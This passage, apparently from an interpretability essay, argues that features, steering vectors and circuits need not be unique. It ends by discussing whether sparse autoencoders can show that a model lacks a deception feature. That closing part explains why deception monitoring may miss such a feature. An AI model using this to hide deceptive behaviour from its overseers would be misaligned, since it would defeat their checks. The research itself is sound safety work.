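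The reply is convincing when the claim is that a feature is the model's own unit of computation, but less convincing when several descriptions serve a purpose equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and neither is meaningless just because it isn't unique.

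In the model that rates reviews, the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise the rating by 1. Someone who only wants to change the rating can use either, so the vector need not be unique. The choice matters if another part of the model uses length, for instance to decide how long a summary should be. Only the answer to the researcher's question must be unique, and it may be the same for many different features. This is close to Xi and Bloem-Reddy's idea of an identifiable task.

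The same test separates harmless from harmful ambiguity in the other examples. A dictionary with separate atoms for "blue" and "square" can describe the same inputs as one with an atom for "blue square", and the better choice depends on whether someone wants to remove everything blue or only blue squares. For the XOR network, either of two circuits may be a good account of how the computation *could* work. But calling one of them the mechanism implies that the network would fail without it, which is false if the other circuit can take over.

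Claims that a model lacks some feature are the hardest to support. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it would never lie. One SAE that contains a deception feature may be enough to show that the model has one, provided the feature passes the causal tests. But if an SAE contains no such feature, another trained from a different seed still might. Even if SAEs trained from different seeds always learned the same features, they could all omit this one if their dictionaries were small.
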